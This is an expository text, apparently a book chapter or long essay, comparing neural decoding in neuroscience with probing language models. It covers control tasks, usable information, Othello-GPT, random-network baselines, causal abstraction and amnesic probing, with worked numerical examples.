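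Classifiers can also decode orientation from fMRI scans of V1, but Ritchie and colleagues point out that nobody is sure why this works. V1 neurons with similar preferences form columns, and in humans the columns that code for orientation are about 2 mm across. A typical voxel is more than 2 mm wide in each direction, which is too coarse to pick out the pattern of columns directly. Proposed explanations include voxels that happen to contain slightly more neurons of one preference than another, biases in the way V1 maps the visual field, and the response at the edges of the gratings. The classifier may therefore decode orientation correctly by relying on the response to the edges of the image.

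Decoding accuracy can be a misleading guide to which brain area specializes in motion. That area is MT, also called V5, where most neurons respond to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI scans with 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in MT, so a scientist comparing these accuracies would pick the wrong area. Later work found a direction-related bias in the responses of V1 and nearby areas but not in MT, which seems to explain the result.

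A failure to decode something is also weak evidence that the brain doesn't represent it. Dubois and colleagues studied regions of the macaque brain that specialize in faces. In the regions nearest the front, recordings showed that single neurons responded strongly to a face's identity, but a classifier could not decode that identity from fMRI.

### Ripe apples and red apples

Decoding can also succeed because the feature that interests the experimenter goes along with another one. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on whether part of the brain represents the ripeness of apples. They define the sensitivity of a neural response r to a feature s as

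sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Here H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone looks at the response, and I(s; r) is how much the response reduces that uncertainty. A sensitivity of 0 means the response doesn't help predict the feature, and 1 means it allows a perfect prediction.

Suppose an experimenter shows a volunteer 50 red apples, of which 45 are ripe, and 50 green ones, of which 5 are ripe. A region of the brain responds only to red. The decoder can guess "ripe" whenever the region responds, and it will be right 90% of the time. The uncertainty about ripeness falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the sensitivity is 0.53. But the region responds the same way to all the red apples, so its response doesn't help distinguish the ripe ones from the unripe. Once the experimenter holds colour fixed, the sensitivity to ripeness is 0.

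Pohl and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a response still tracks the feature when other features stay the same. The test only covers the features that an experimenter thinks of. They treat use as a separate matter, which they call functionality. A response is functional with respect to ripeness if later processing, such as the decision to eat the apple, gets its information about ripeness from that response. The sensitivity formula doesn't include later processing, so a high score can't show whether a response is functional.

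### Linking decoding to behaviour

Checking whether a decoding result relates to what people do can strengthen it. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned volunteers while they tried to tell shapes apart. The shape's category could be decoded both from early visual areas, which map the visual field, and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area. Decoding from the later area worked only on trials where the volunteer answered correctly, while decoding from the early areas worked equally well on correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that the volunteers' answers depended on the information in the later area and not on that in the early areas.

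Ritchie and colleagues consider this kind of link valuable but not enough. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, although V1 mainly represents simple features such as orientation. That activity may influence later areas that do represent what the person sees. A region can also carry information that correlates with behaviour but is in the wrong format for the rest of the brain to use directly.

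Their own proposal is to predict behaviour from the arrangement of the brain patterns, with the help of a psychological model. One such model says that people categorize a stimulus quickly when it is a clear case and slowly when it is near the boundary between categories. A linear classifier has a boundary too, and the distance of a pattern h from it is

distance = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, found by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. For the probe in the earlier worked example, ‖w‖ is about 1.58. The activation (2, −1), with its score of 1.5, is therefore about 0.95 from the boundary, and (0, 1), with its score of −0.5, is about 0.32 away. If these were patterns in someone's brain, the model would predict a faster response to the stimulus that produced the first one.

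In two studies of how people categorize objects, Carlson, Ritchie and their colleagues found that people tended to respond faster when a brain pattern was farther from the classifier's boundary. One study used fMRI and the other used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Sha and colleagues asked people to judge how similar various animals and objects were, and compared these judgements with the similarity of brain patterns. The patterns that matched people's judgements seemed to follow a gradual scale from inanimate to animate, without a sharp division between animals and objects. An experimenter who had trained a classifier with only the labels "animate" and "inanimate" could have missed this gradation.

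This approach is better than relying on accuracy, because reaction times and similarity judgements depend on how the brain processes its own signals. Ritchie and colleagues don't claim that these studies settle what the patterns represent. The studies are correlational, and a region that only receives a copy of the relevant activity could show the same arrangement. Pohl and colleagues give more weight to direct interventions. For example, Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and the reported direction shifted towards it.

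Researchers would need to adapt the proposal before applying it to a language model. A standard transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so a single step has no obvious equivalent of reaction time. They could instead test whether distance from a probe's boundary predicts the model's errors or the probabilities it assigns to different answers.

### Decoding decimal digits from a binary code

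Scientists don't know a real brain's code in advance, so they can't easily check what they infer from decoding. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2017) avoided this problem in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* by using a simulation in which they chose the code.

They wrote each whole number from 0 to 99,999 in binary, as a string of 17 zeros and ones that represented activity in 17 voxels. They also described each number by its five decimal digits, so that 3,497 became 0, 3, 4, 9, 7. The digits represented the features a scientist might use to describe a stimulus, such as how colourful or noisy an object is.

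Popov and colleagues trained a linear model on 90% of the numbers to predict the binary pattern from the decimal digits. For each of the remaining 10,000 numbers, they ranked all 10,000 real patterns by closeness to the predicted one and scored the prediction by how high the correct pattern ranked. An average score of 1 would mean the correct pattern was always closest, and guessing would give about 0.5. The average was 0.7, well above chance, although the patterns contained no decimal digits.

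For example, the first decimal digit of a five-digit number is a good guide to its first binary digit because both depend on the size of the number. The first binary digit stands for 65,536, so it is 1 for numbers from 65,536 upwards and 0 for smaller numbers. It is therefore always 1 for five-digit numbers that begin with 7, 8 or 9, and always 0 for those that begin with 5 or less. Only for numbers that begin with 6 can it be either.

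Popov and colleagues think that studies of the brain can make the same mistake. Fernandino and colleagues (2016) had people rate words for colour, motion, sound, shape and action. They used the ratings to predict brain activity for new words, with an average accuracy of 61%, and concluded that the brain represents concepts as combinations of sensory and motor features. But the ratings would also predict the activity if the brain regions encoded how often words occur together, because words with similar ratings tend to occur alongside similar words. The result does count against the view that the brain's code for concepts is only arbitrarily related to those features.

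*Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations* (Popov, Ostarek and Tenison, 2018), a longer version of the work, contains three simulations in which accuracy was high even though the codes differed. The predictions had systematic errors that were not visible in the overall accuracy. Popov and colleagues recommend comparing rival models, checking how much of the predictable activity the best one leaves unexplained, and changing what people attend to to see whether the results change.

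The binary and decimal codes represent the same numbers, so if the content is just the number, the decoder was right about the content and wrong only about the format. But a researcher who used the simulation to argue that the voxels represent decimal digits would be wrong about what they encode. A probe with the label "the first digit is 7" could lead to the same mistake, because it might do well on a network that encodes only the approximate size of the number.

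### How far the analogy extends to probes

Some of the problems with brain scans don't arise for neural networks. A researcher can record every number in an activation exactly, without averaging over thousands of neurons, and can give the network the same input again with no change in its state. So uncertainty about what a voxel measures is no reason to distrust a probe. But greedy classifiers and correlated features cause the same problems in both fields. *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles* demonstrates the risk for neuroscience by applying a linear decoder for cats to the last hidden layer of an image-recognition network, and describes how such a test can overestimate what the network represents. The chance level depends on how many labels the experimenter supplies, and an experimenter studying a brain region doesn't know everything the region distinguishes.

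The comparison with perception supports two claims about networks:

- **Processing after an encoded stage need not be an agent.** If the visual system can allow for a shadow by combining signals from neighbouring patches, a later layer of a network can likewise combine the numbers in an activation without anyone there to look at them.
- **One system can produce conflicting answers.** A decoder trained on someone's visual responses might output "B is lighter" while the person correctly says that the patches match. If a probe and a language model's answer disagree, the disagreement doesn't show by itself that either has gone wrong.

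It does not support three further claims:

- **What an experimenter decodes is available to the system.** The edges of a grating may let a classifier identify its orientation from V1, even if the brain identifies it in another way. A probe can likewise rely on a difference between activations that has no effect on the network's later layers.
- **A probe takes the place of later perceptual processing.** As Kriegeskorte and Douglas note, most decoders work back from brain activity to the stimulus, while the brain works forward from the stimulus to an action. The output of an ordinary probe goes to the researcher, and the network would give the same answer if nobody had trained the probe.
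- **A network has experience.** The puzzle about the illusion began with how the squares look to people. A network could rank grey patches exactly as people do, by calculating how common they are in different surroundings, and it would still be an open question whether anything looks any way to it.

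## How much of the decoded content comes from the probe?

### Decoding from the retina

Suppose a scientist trains a powerful decoder on recordings from someone's retina, and the decoder learns to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The retina responds to light without recognizing any animals, and the decoder worked out which patterns of light come from cats. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", and *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) warns that researchers who use probes face it too.

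The problem follows from a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the reduction in uncertainty measured in the apple example. The theorem says that for any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing X can lose information about Y but can't add any, so a later layer can't contain more information about Y than an earlier one.

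It follows that a powerful enough decoder can find in layer 1 whatever a linear probe finds in layer 20. A researcher can build one simply by copying layers 2 to 20 of the network and putting the linear probe on top. This layer 1 probe has exactly the same accuracy as the original, but the copied layers perform most of its computation.

In a transformer, the theorem applies to all of a layer's activations taken together. A single token's activation can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings in information from other tokens.

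### The mind-reader who knows German

Goedecke explains in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* how his mind-reader could find German verbs in the brain of someone who can't recognize them. The person's brain responds in some way to each combination of letters. The mind-reader knows which combinations form verbs, and so can piece these responses together into a pattern that occurs whenever the person sees a verb.

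Goedecke's AI version applies a probe the size of GPT-4 to a toy language model with 100 million parameters. The toy model can't answer questions about what Bob thinks Anna knows. The probe might still detect that a text is about one person's beliefs about another person's beliefs, because the activations contain enough information about the words for the probe to infer this.

He also compares the mistake to saying that an endless row of zeros encodes the prime numbers because someone could pick out the right positions in it. This comparison goes too far, because the row is the same whatever the decoder is supposed to find out, so it can't help the decoder predict anything. The mind-reader depends on the person's brain responding differently to different letters, and a probe that does well on new inputs must also use differences between activations. But the probe may supply the rule that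 turns those differences into "verb" or "not a verb", and a more powerful probe can supply a more complicated rule.

### Information that a decoder can use

Mutual information does not depend on how hard the decoding rule is to compute. An encrypted message contains as much of it as the original text because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, even though it is useless to everyone else. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a kind of information that depends on what the decoder can compute.

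They start with a set of permitted decoders, V. Each decoder takes an input x and assigns a probability to every possible value of y. Its loss is the penalty used in training a probe, but measured in bits, with log₂ in place of ln. Giving the correct value a probability of 0.5 therefore costs 1 bit. Two quantities then matter:

- H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can achieve without seeing X.
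- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can achieve when it sees X.

The usable information is the difference between them:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues require that the decoders in V be able to ignore their input, for example by setting their weights to zero. This ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

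Usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message can raise its usable information from almost nothing to a large amount. A network's layers can also increase usable information, which fits Alain and Bengio's explanation of why their linear probes improved from layer to layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that an activation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear way may have a lot of mutual information with the property but little usable information about it.

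*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative", where the observer is a set of functions, V. Once V is fixed, the amount of usable information doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, although the term sounds like Searle's claim that computation exists only relative to an observer. V can represent part of the network instead of a researcher's tools. If it contains the functions that the next layer could compute, the measure describes what information is available to that layer, without reference to an outside interpreter.

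### A worked example

The logical operation XOR shows how usable information can appear without any new mutual information. Suppose two bits, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Half of the labels are 1, so the best prediction without seeing the bits gives each label a probability of 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit.

A logistic probe, which is the kind of linear probe described earlier, computes

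p = sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

It gives the four possible inputs these scores:

| x₁, x₂ | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | b |
| 0, 1 | 1 | b + w₂ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | b + w₁ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | b + w₁ + w₂ |

A correct probe would give high scores to the two inputs with label 1 and low scores to the other two. But the scores in each pair add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, so both pairs always have the same average. Raising that average reduces the loss on one pair and increases it on the other. Spreading the scores within a pair doesn't help either, since the loss grows faster the further a score goes in the wrong direction. The loss is therefore lowest when the weights and bias are all zero and the probe outputs 0.5 for every input. That loss is still 1 bit, so the two input bits contain 0 bits of usable information about the label for logistic probes.

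Accuracy can make a probe look better than its loss does. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −0.5, the probe classifies three of the four inputs correctly, an accuracy of 75%. But it gives label 1 a probability of 0.82 for the input (1, 1), whose label is 0. That mistake raises the average loss to about 1.13 bits, which is worse than ignoring the input.

An unrestricted decoder can output 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they don't. Its loss is then 0, so the same two bits contain 1 bit of usable information for unrestricted decoders.

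Now suppose that the next layers of a network compute

r₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

r₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h = r₁ − 2r₂

For the four inputs in the table, h is 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. A logistic probe on h with a weight of 20 and an offset of −10 gives the correct label a probability of over 0.9999 for every input. Larger weights can bring the loss as close to 0 as we like. The usable information for logistic probes has gone from 0 bits to 1, although the mutual information was 1 bit throughout.

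A researcher could also put these three formulas inside the probe. A probe with a hidden layer, known as an MLP probe, can compute r₁ and r₂ from the original bits and would predict the labels as accurately as the logistic probe does from h, even though the network has not computed XOR.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model, and probes that give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as singular noun or verb.

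For their control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of these 45 labels at random. If "cat" happened to get label 17, then 17 was the correct answer for "cat" in every sentence. Knowing grammar is no help with this task. The probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorize the label that goes with it. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

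selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The results for the first layer of ELMo were as follows:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points at labeling parts of speech and by 21.6 points at memorizing arbitrary labels. Its slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that the activations encode them nonlinearly. Shrinking the hidden layer made the MLP probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the probe's values to zero during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

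Selectivity can also change how researchers rank layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which could help a probe memorize their usual parts of speech.

A probe can only learn the control task if the activations let it tell words apart, so accuracy on that task depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score for parts of speech, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion, so the paper questions the assumption that the probe alone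 is responsible for its success on random labels.

A control task tests for only one way a probe can do well, so Barez and colleagues claim too much when they say that high selectivity shows that the representation genuinely encodes the property. A probe that had learned to detect the ending "-ly" would be selective, because it would be good at identifying adverbs and bad at predicting random labels, but it would be decoding spelling.

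Researchers have since designed control tasks for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched (copied) into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the paper's controls gives all the activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. All 50 main probes outperformed this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they were detecting something besides position.

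### Should researchers restrict their probes?

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 to choosing weak probes. They argued that researchers who want to know how much information an activation contains about grammar should use the best probe they can find. Adding decoders to a set can never raise its minimum loss, so restricting the set can never improve the estimate of mutual information. In the XOR example, a researcher who allowed only logistic probes would conclude that the two bits contain no information about the label, even though they completely determine it.

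Networks seem to store some things in ways that suit linear probes badly. Lee and colleagues list several examples. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight line can still separate one day from the other six, so a linear probe could detect Wednesday. But Csordás and colleagues found that a GRU, a different type of network, uses concentric layers to encode a token's position, and no straight line can separate an inner layer from an outer one.

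Following Pimentel's advice has the drawback illustrated by the retina. If a network's layers keep every input distinct, a powerful enough probe can decode the same properties from every layer, an observation Ivanova and colleagues credit to Pimentel's own paper. An unrestricted probe therefore can't show which layers contributed to the processing.

Ivanova and colleagues think that the right probe depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who wants to predict an illness from a brain scan needs only accuracy and has no reason to restrict the decoder. Someone who wants to know what later parts of the system can use should choose a decoder that resembles those parts. Neuroscientists often choose a linear decoder for this purpose, but Ivanova and colleagues note that most steps from one layer to the next in language models are nonlinear. A component may begin with a weighted sum,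 as Saurez and colleagues stress, but the layer as a whole can compute something like XOR. A linear probe may therefore underestimate what the next layer can use.

Some researchers avoid choosing a single cut-off for probe complexity. In another 2020 paper, Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting how accuracy increases as the probe becomes more complex. Voita and Titov measured how long a description of the labels has to be for someone who already has the activations, which shows how easily a property can be decoded as well as whether it can be. These methods make the probe's contribution visible, but the researcher still has to decide how much complexity is too much.

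I think the dispute is less deep than it looks, because the two sides are measuring different things.

Pimentel's argument concerns the total information in an activation, while a restricted probe measures how much of that information a particular kind of decoder can extract, so neither quantity can replace the other.

### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is an example of how a probe's labels and its power can interact. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict the legal next moves from a list of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

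Li and colleagues then tried to decode the board from the model's activations, using a separate probe to classify each square as empty, black or white. MLP probes succeeded, but linear probes did badly. This could be because the model stored the board in a nonlinear form, or because the MLP probes were computing the board from information about the moves.

When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", linear probes reached 99% accuracy, so the model did store the board in a form that a weighted sum could decode. The new labels also suit the game because the rules are the same for both players, so the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is.

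The XOR example explains why the old labels caused trouble. A disc that is "mine" is black when it is black's turn and white when it is white's turn. A disc is therefore black if "mine" and "black to move" are either both true or both false, which is XOR with the answers reversed. A linear probe can't combine two facts in this way, even if each is easy to decode separately, but an MLP probe can. The original MLP probes were probably doing this conversion, but the information about the board was already in the model.

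Li and colleagues also edited the decoded board by changing an activation until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. When the model continued from the changed activation, its predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the edited board. Nanda and colleagues later produced similar changes just by adding a vector to the activation. These results are evidence that the model uses what the probes decoded, which high probe accuracy alone could not show.

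Choosing the right label is also hard when researchers find a direction first and name it afterwards. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. This activity alone would fit the labels "bridge" and "famous landmark" equally well. Templeton and colleagues, who found the pattern, therefore checked that it was most strongly active only when the text or image was about the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz note that a sceptic could still say that any model that predicts text well will have internal states that correlate with things in the world, and that a correlation doesn't make a state about the bridge.

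### Probing networks that have learned nothing

Control tasks keep the network and replace the labels with random ones. Researchers can also keep the labels and replace the network with one that has random weights. A probe's success on this untrained network can't be due to anything the network learned.

Researchers found in 2018 and 2019 that probes could do surprisingly well on random networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) turn the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested so many voxels, without correcting for chance, that some seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

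To test a probe, Méloux and colleagues train it on the real network and then on B copies of the network with random weights. They estimate the probability of getting such a good result from a random network as

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

Each of the three experiments used 20 random networks. The network was BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018, in the first two experiments and Pythia-160M, a small model that researchers often use for experiments, in the third.

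| What the probe predicted | Network | Layers that did better than the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Final layers |

The first result is the most striking, because the probe did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT. A probe can work on a random network because the network scrambles its input without necessarily losing any of it. "Excellent" and "terrible" still produce different activations, and the probe can learn from the labels which word belongs in a positive review.

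BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer has to beat all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The later layers showed a clear upward trend compared with the random networks, and a larger experiment might have detected a difference.

The result also depends on what the researchers randomize. In the experiment on places, Méloux and colleagues kept the model's token embeddings and randomized only the layers after them. The embeddings already contained some information about where places are, so the test measured what the later layers added to it. Measuring what the whole model had learned would have required randomizing the embeddings too.

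Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well, and a comparison with random networks can't distinguish between them.

### What unrestricted mappings can match

Experiments like the edits to Othello-GPT change the network's behaviour instead of only predicting a label, but they can still have these problems, because the researcher needs a mapping between activations and the things they supposedly encode. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, it can perform the computation attributed to the network, just as a probe can.

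They study a method called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names. If the first person mentioned is the giver, it answers with the second person's name, and otherwise with the first person's. The test goes as follows:

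1. Run the network on this sentence and on another in which the first person mentioned is the giver, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Use the mapping to convert both activations into new lists of numbers, some of which are supposed to encode the order of the names.
3. Replace those numbers in the first list with the ones from the second, and convert the result back into an activation.
4. Let the network continue from this activation, and check whether it now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would.

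Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. Researchers train the mapping to maximize this accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the mapping, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and network that meet five conditions. The network must solve the task, there must be at most countably many possible inputs, and the network's structure must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Every layer must also keep different inputs distinct, and every output must be reachable from some activation at each layer. These last two conditions let the mapping identify the input from the activation, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose an activation that makes the rest of the network give that answer.

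Their experiments go further than the theorem, because the mappings also worked on networks that could not do the task. A nonlinear mapping reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. The mappings also matched the algorithm to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which were too small to learn the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training, including before the first step.

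Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy improved roughly in step with the model's performance, which is closer to what one would hope for. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify it as a reason to prefer linear mappings. In some cases even a linear mapping matched the algorithm more often than the network solved the task, so the mapping may have learned part of the task itself.

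Testing on unfamiliar inputs was more revealing. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The mapping had apparently learned what to do with particular names rather than where the network encodes their order. Researchers can check a probe the same way, by testing it on words or subjects absent from its training data.

The Othello-GPT edits still have some value as evidence despite this result, because adding a vector is a very restricted change and the network must still compute which moves have become legal. But a successful edit is convincing only to the extent that the mapping that produced it was restricted. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, proposes taking those restrictions from linguistic theory. Researchers would then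 have to say in advance which mappings they would accept, and an experiment could prove them wrong.

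## Does the network itself use what the probe decodes?

Consider a toy network whose activation at one layer is just two numbers, a and b. The rest of the network consists of a single step:

output = 3a

Suppose that b is 1 when the input sentence is true and −1 when it is false, and that a depends on something else about the sentence. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) then classifies every sentence correctly. For the activation (1, 1), the network's output is 3. The output stays at 3 if a researcher sets b to 0, but becomes −3 if she instead changes a to −1.

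The final step is a consumer of a, but it ignores b. A consumer uses an activation's information about a property if changing the part of the activation that carries this information would change what the consumer does. The probe's accuracy can't show whether a consumer uses the information, because accuracy depends only on the activations and the labels. It would be just as high if the output were 3b.

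If a and b are equal for every sentence in the data, a probe will be perfectly accurate whether it relies on a, b or their average. A researcher who only watches the network process ordinary sentences will never see the two numbers differ, so she has to change one of them herself to find out which one the network uses.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, develops this idea into a general test. She proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property:

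- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept conditions like these, and Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a full definition. Her main contribution is to explain how researchers could test each condition with probes.

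The information criterion is the easiest to test, because a probe that predicts the property well on new inputs is enough to satisfy it. In the toy network, b meets this criterion.

To test whether the network uses information about a property, a researcher should ideally remove that information from an activation, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network does worse. But the information has to be removed in the form that the later layers decode, and nobody knows what that form is. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers. The researcher trains many successful probes of kinds that the later layers might plausibly resemble, such as small linear ones, and looks for a change to the activation that makes all of them less certain. Harding measures uncertainty by the entropy of a probe's output. An output of 0.82, as in the first worked example, has an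 entropy of about 0.7 bits, and moving the output towards 0.5 raises the entropy towards 1 bit. The change must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties roughly the same, a requirement Harding calls the control condition.

The network must also do worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If intervening on the information about singular and plural makes the two words equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it may be doing worse, but it can still tell singular from plural, so the intervention has presumably disturbed something else, such as tense.

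Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. She changes the activation so that the outputs of the part-of-speech probes move towards "noun" while those of the probes for other properties stay roughly the same. If BERT then assigns a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, this supports her explanation.

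Harding's test stipulates the network's task to avoid the question of whether a language model's states mean anything independently of human interpretation. Her criteria can therefore show that a network uses a state to perform a task, but a person may still have chosen that task.

No experiment can meet the criteria perfectly, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding presents the criteria as an ideal that experiments approximate to different degrees.

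### Usable and used

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable the system to behave robustly in ways that relate to the feature. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

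Yetman illustrates the conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk can't exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a driver doesn't use that information, so for her the map doesn't represent the ink.

These conditions apply across tasks, unlike Harding's criteria, since a map of Toronto should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city. Yetman also leaves out misrepresentation. A representation's accuracy doesn't explain success or failure by itself, since a driver who systematically misuses an accurate map will reliably get lost, and a map that is right only about the highways is enough for a driver who never leaves them.

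The condition that the system can exploit the information is hard to test with a probe. Yetman suggests that if a carefully chosen small probe can decode something, the network can exploit it, because a large network can learn any function that a small linear probe can. But in the toy network, a linear probe decodes b perfectly, and the final step can't respond to b without retraining. The probe's success shows that a network could have learned to use the information. Testing whether this network can use it requires an intervention, which Yetman also recommends.

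Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, ask separately whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls is usually useless, even if a linear decoder can easily read it from the rat's brain. Signals in the retina contain useful information about objects, but in an unusable format. A state can also be both useful and usable without affecting anything the animal does.

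| Question | Harding | Yetman | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state carry information about the property? | Information | Information | Carries information |
| Is the information relevant to the system's goals? | Depends on the chosen task | No separate condition | Useful |
| Could the system use it? | Built into the choice of probes | Exploitability | Usable format |
| Does it affect what the system does? | Use | Behavior and role | Actually used |

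Baker and colleagues allow a state to count as a "representation" even if the system doesn't use it. An engineer who wants to adapt a network to a new task needs to know what information its activations contain, even if the original network didn't use that information. But whether the network used it matters to someone who wants to explain why the network made a particular mistake.

Their idea of use also covers more than changes in behaviour. If neurons in the prefrontal cortex hold information in working memory, the memory system has used it even if the animal never acts on it. Similarly, the toy network could have another part that copies b into a memory that nothing reads. b would then have a consumer, but setting b to 0 would change only the memory, not the output. Harding's test measures effects on the output, so it would miss this, although she suggests that researchers could also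 measure an intervention's effect one layer at a time.

### Removing a property

Two papers from 2020 drew attention to the difference between what a probe can decode from a language model and what the model uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2020) studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they encoded linguistic properties the task didn't require. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. For example, it removed information about parts of speech before BERT's final step, in which the model predicts a word.

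They removed a property by projection. The researcher trains a linear probe with weights w and replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The weighted sum w·h′ is then always 0, so the probe gives the same output for every input. Another linear probe may still find the property in what remains, so the researcher trains a new one, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes fail. In the toy network, w is (0, 1), and the projection turns (1, 1) into (1, 0). The output stays at 3, which correctly indicates that the final step doesn't use b.

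Elazar and colleagues concluded that a property can be easy to decode even if the model doesn't use it for its main task. As a control, they also projected out random directions, because deleting part of an activation can hurt performance regardless of what that part encodes.

Harding argues that this method can remove both too little and too much. It removes only what linear probes can find, and a nonlinear probe can sometimes recover the property afterwards, so nonlinear later layers might do the same. It can also affect other properties. Suppose that truth influences both numbers in the toy network, so that the probe's weights are (1, 1). If the activation is (2, 0), then w·h and ‖w‖² are both 2, and the projection gives

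(2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1)

The output falls from 6 to 3. But *a* may also carry information about sentence length, and the network may have needed only that. Removing a random direction is a poor control for this, because it may leave the length information intact.

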